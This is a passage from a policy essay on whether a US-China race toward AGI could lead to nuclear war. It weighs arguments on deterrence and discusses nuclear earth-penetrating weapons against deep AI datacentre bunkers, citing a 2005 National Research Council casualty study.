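To show that a vague threat can deter, they note that American generals have suggested the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. But if Washington might respond that way to a cyberattack, it cannot safely assume that Beijing would treat hundreds of missiles as less serious.

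The case for running such a risk depends on what AGI could do. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, thinks AGI would not provide a reliable way to destroy a rival's nuclear forces or a perfect defence against them. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them, and nobody could test a disarming strike realistically beforehand. If Fearon is right, either China or the United States could lose the AI race and still deter the other, so neither would need to risk a nuclear war to stop its rival. But as Kreps and colleagues point out, leaders act on what they believe, and a mistaken fear of losing their deterrent could still lead them to attack.

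### Nuclear weapons against deep bunkers

Deep bunkers create a different route to nuclear war, in which the attacker uses nuclear weapons first. The United States probably has too few large conventional bombs to destroy every chip in the hypothetical gigawatt bunker. A president who believed the country's survival was at stake might consider using a nuclear weapon instead.

The National Research Council's 2005 study found that a nuclear weapon exploded at the surface would need to be 15 to 25 times as powerful as one exploded a few metres underground to do the same damage to a bunker. Nuclear weapons that penetrate the ground before exploding could therefore threaten many, but not all, of the facilities that conventional bombs cannot reach.

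No penetrator can go deep enough to contain a nuclear explosion. The explosion would throw radioactive rock and soil into the air, and the wind would carry the fallout away from the site. The committee estimated that an attack in or near a densely populated city would cause from thousands to more than a million casualties. An attack in a remote area would cause from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, depending on the wind and the weapon's power. For a target in a city, a penetrator would cause between a tenth and a half as many casualties as a surface explosion 25 times as powerful.

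The United States has had a nuclear bomb designed to penetrate the ground, the B61-11, since 1997. The government dropped plans for a new one, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, in 2005 after Congress refused to fund it. In 2025 the United States began producing the B61-13, a guided bomb meant partly for harder military targets. An aircraft has to drop either bomb close to the target, so its crew would face the same air defences as a B-2 carrying the GBU-57. A ballistic missile would get through more easily, but existing missile warheads explode at or above the surface, so they would need a higher yield to do the same damage to a bunker and would produce more fallout.

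The main reason to expect Chinese restraint is China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which would no longer apply if the attacker used any of these weapons. China has far more warheads than the United States has interceptors. In most cases the attacker could instead use conventional missiles against the bunker's outside power lines and water intakes. An attacker would be most tempted to use a nuclear weapon against a bunker that could run without outside power or water, but nobody has yet built one that runs at a gigawatt.
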